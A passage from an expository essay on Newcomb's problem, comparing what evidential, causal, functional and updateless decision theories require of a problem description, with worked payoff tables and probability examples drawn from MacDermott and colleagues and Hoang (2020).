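MacDermott and colleagues also ask how someone could find out what each theory requires. For EDT, an observer need only record what similar people do and win when they face the same problem. For CDT, an experimenter could assign acts at random, provided the predictor could not foresee the assignments. For the updateless version of CDT, the experimenter would assign decision rules instead of acts.

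We can apply these three methods to a predictor that goes by hair colour and one that reads people's decision rules. Suppose each correctly predicts 90 per cent of one-boxers and 90 per cent of two-boxers, half the participants would take one box if left alone, and nobody knows which predictor is in use. The average winnings would be as follows, with one-boxers first.

| What the experimenter does | The predictor goes by hair colour | The predictor reads the decision rule |
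|---|---|---|
| Watches people choose | $900,000 and $101,000 | $900,000 and $101,000 |
| Assigns acts at random after the prediction | $500,000 and $501,000 | $500,000 and $501,000 |
| Assigns rules at random before the prediction | $500,000 and $501,000 | $900,000 and $101,000 |

Only assigning people new decision rules can distinguish the two predictors, because a person with a new rule still has the same hair. Watching people choose cannot distinguish them, however many people take part, and neither can assigning acts. Sjölander's imaginary policy-maker assigns rules by making a whole population adopt one decision theory.

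None of the three methods does quite what FDT requires. An experimenter would have to change the output of the chooser's function in everything that computes it to learn how a twin's choice depends on that function. MacDermott and colleagues, like Yudkowsky and Soares, think that how to work out the effects of such a change is an unsolved problem.

### What each theory requires

With the standard prizes, EDT, CDT and FDT all recommend one-boxing when it raises the chance of a full box by more than 0.001, but they measure the rise in different ways.

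| Theory | What the description must preserve | What it may then leave out |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | How much more likely a full box is given one-boxing than given two-boxing, in light of everything the chooser knows | What produces the correlation, and whether the prediction came first |
| CDT | How much taking one box would raise the chance of a full box through its effects | The predictor's accuracy, and any correlation that the act does not cause |
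| FDT | How much the output "one box" would raise the chance of a full box | What the predictor is made of, and whether the dependence is causal |

If a predictor is right 90 per cent of the time about each act and the chooser has no further evidence, the EDT figure is 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8. If the predictor relies on hair colour, the CDT and FDT figures are both 0. If it works out on paper what her decision function returns, the CDT figure is still 0, but the FDT figure is 0.8. If it waits for her announcement, all three figures are 0.8. If it might be simulating her, the CDT calculation must also include her credence that she is the simulated person, and the threshold for that credence is just under 0.1 per cent.

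The words "everything the chooser knows" in the first row are important. In *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, Hoang (2020) considers a predictor that has all of the chooser's data and perhaps more. It estimates the probability that she will take one box and fills the opaque box with that probability. Hoang separates the part of her that forms beliefs from the part that makes decisions, so she can be uncertain about what she will do. If the predictor has no data beyond her own, it will assign the same probability to her one-boxing as she does. Her act then gives her no evidence about what is in the opaque box, and she should take both boxes. If she expects the predictor to know nearly everything about how she decides, she should take one. Hoang calls these comparisons counterfactual, but they use ordinary conditional probabilities, so they give the same recommendations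 as EDT.

The predictor's advantage can be quite small. Suppose the chooser thinks she is equally likely to take one box or both, and expects the predictor's extra data to move its estimate to either 51 or 49 per cent. If she takes one box, the estimate was more likely to be 51 per cent, and the average chance of a full box is

0.51 × 0.51 + 0.49 × 0.49 = 0.5002

If she takes both, it is 0.4998. The difference is worth only $400, so EDT recommends two-boxing. If the estimates are 52 and 48 per cent, the difference is worth $1,600 and EDT recommends one-boxing.

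Hoang also proves that in some problems the description must include the chooser's probabilities for her own acts. For example, a predictor might know how likely she thinks she is to choose each of ten closed boxes, and put a prize in the first box to which she gives a probability of 10 per cent or less. She can work out which box that is, but by her own estimate there is at least a 90 per cent chance that she will choose a different one. If she had given that box a probability above 10 per cent, the predictor would have put the prize elsewhere. A table that listed only where the prize was would be accurate only for her current probabilities, and would be a poor guide to how she should change them.

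### Whether needing more detail is a fault

EDT and CDT each need one figure about the box. A success rate for each act supplies EDT's figure, and a stipulation that the choice has no effect on the contents supplies CDT's. The informal argument against theories that require more detail therefore depends mostly on which figure the problem statement happens to include.

Needing less information is an advantage only if the missing information doesn't affect which choice is right. Someone who recommended diets based on total cholesterol would need one blood measurement instead of two, but would sometimes recommend the harmful diet. Two-boxers think relying on the predictor's success rate is the same kind of mistake, and followers of EDT disagree. Counting the details each theory needs cannot settle that disagreement.

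The complaint is stronger against FDT, because nobody knows how to obtain the information it needs. MacDermott and colleagues suggest replacing it with an updateless version of EDT, which uses only the correlation between a person's decision rule and the outcome. They think the two theories differ only in problems that philosophers consider poorly defined, such as the smoking lesion. But they would also differ when the predictor goes by hair colour. If red-haired people tend to have a one-boxing rule, having that rule is evidence of a full box, so updateless EDT recommends one-boxing to someone who does not know her hair colour, while FDT recommends two-boxing. Updateless EDT is easier to apply because it ignores the distinction FDT was supposed to make between predictions that depend on a person's decision rule and predictions that are only correlated with it.

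A chooser who lacks a detail can still use a theory that needs it if she can assign probabilities to the possibilities. Suppose she knows that the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time about each act. She thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that it relies on a trait like hair colour, a 29 per cent chance that it models her decision function without creating anyone who might be her, and a 1 per cent chance that it uses a trapdoor that works nine times in ten. The EDT figure is 0.8 whatever the method. The FDT figure is 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.24, because both the model and the trapdoor depend on what her function returns. The CDT figure is 0.01 × 0.8, or 0.008. All three figures are above 0.001, so all three theories recommend taking one box. If she later learns something that lowers the chance of a trapdoor to 0.1 per cent, the CDT figure falls to 0.0008, and CDT recommends taking both.
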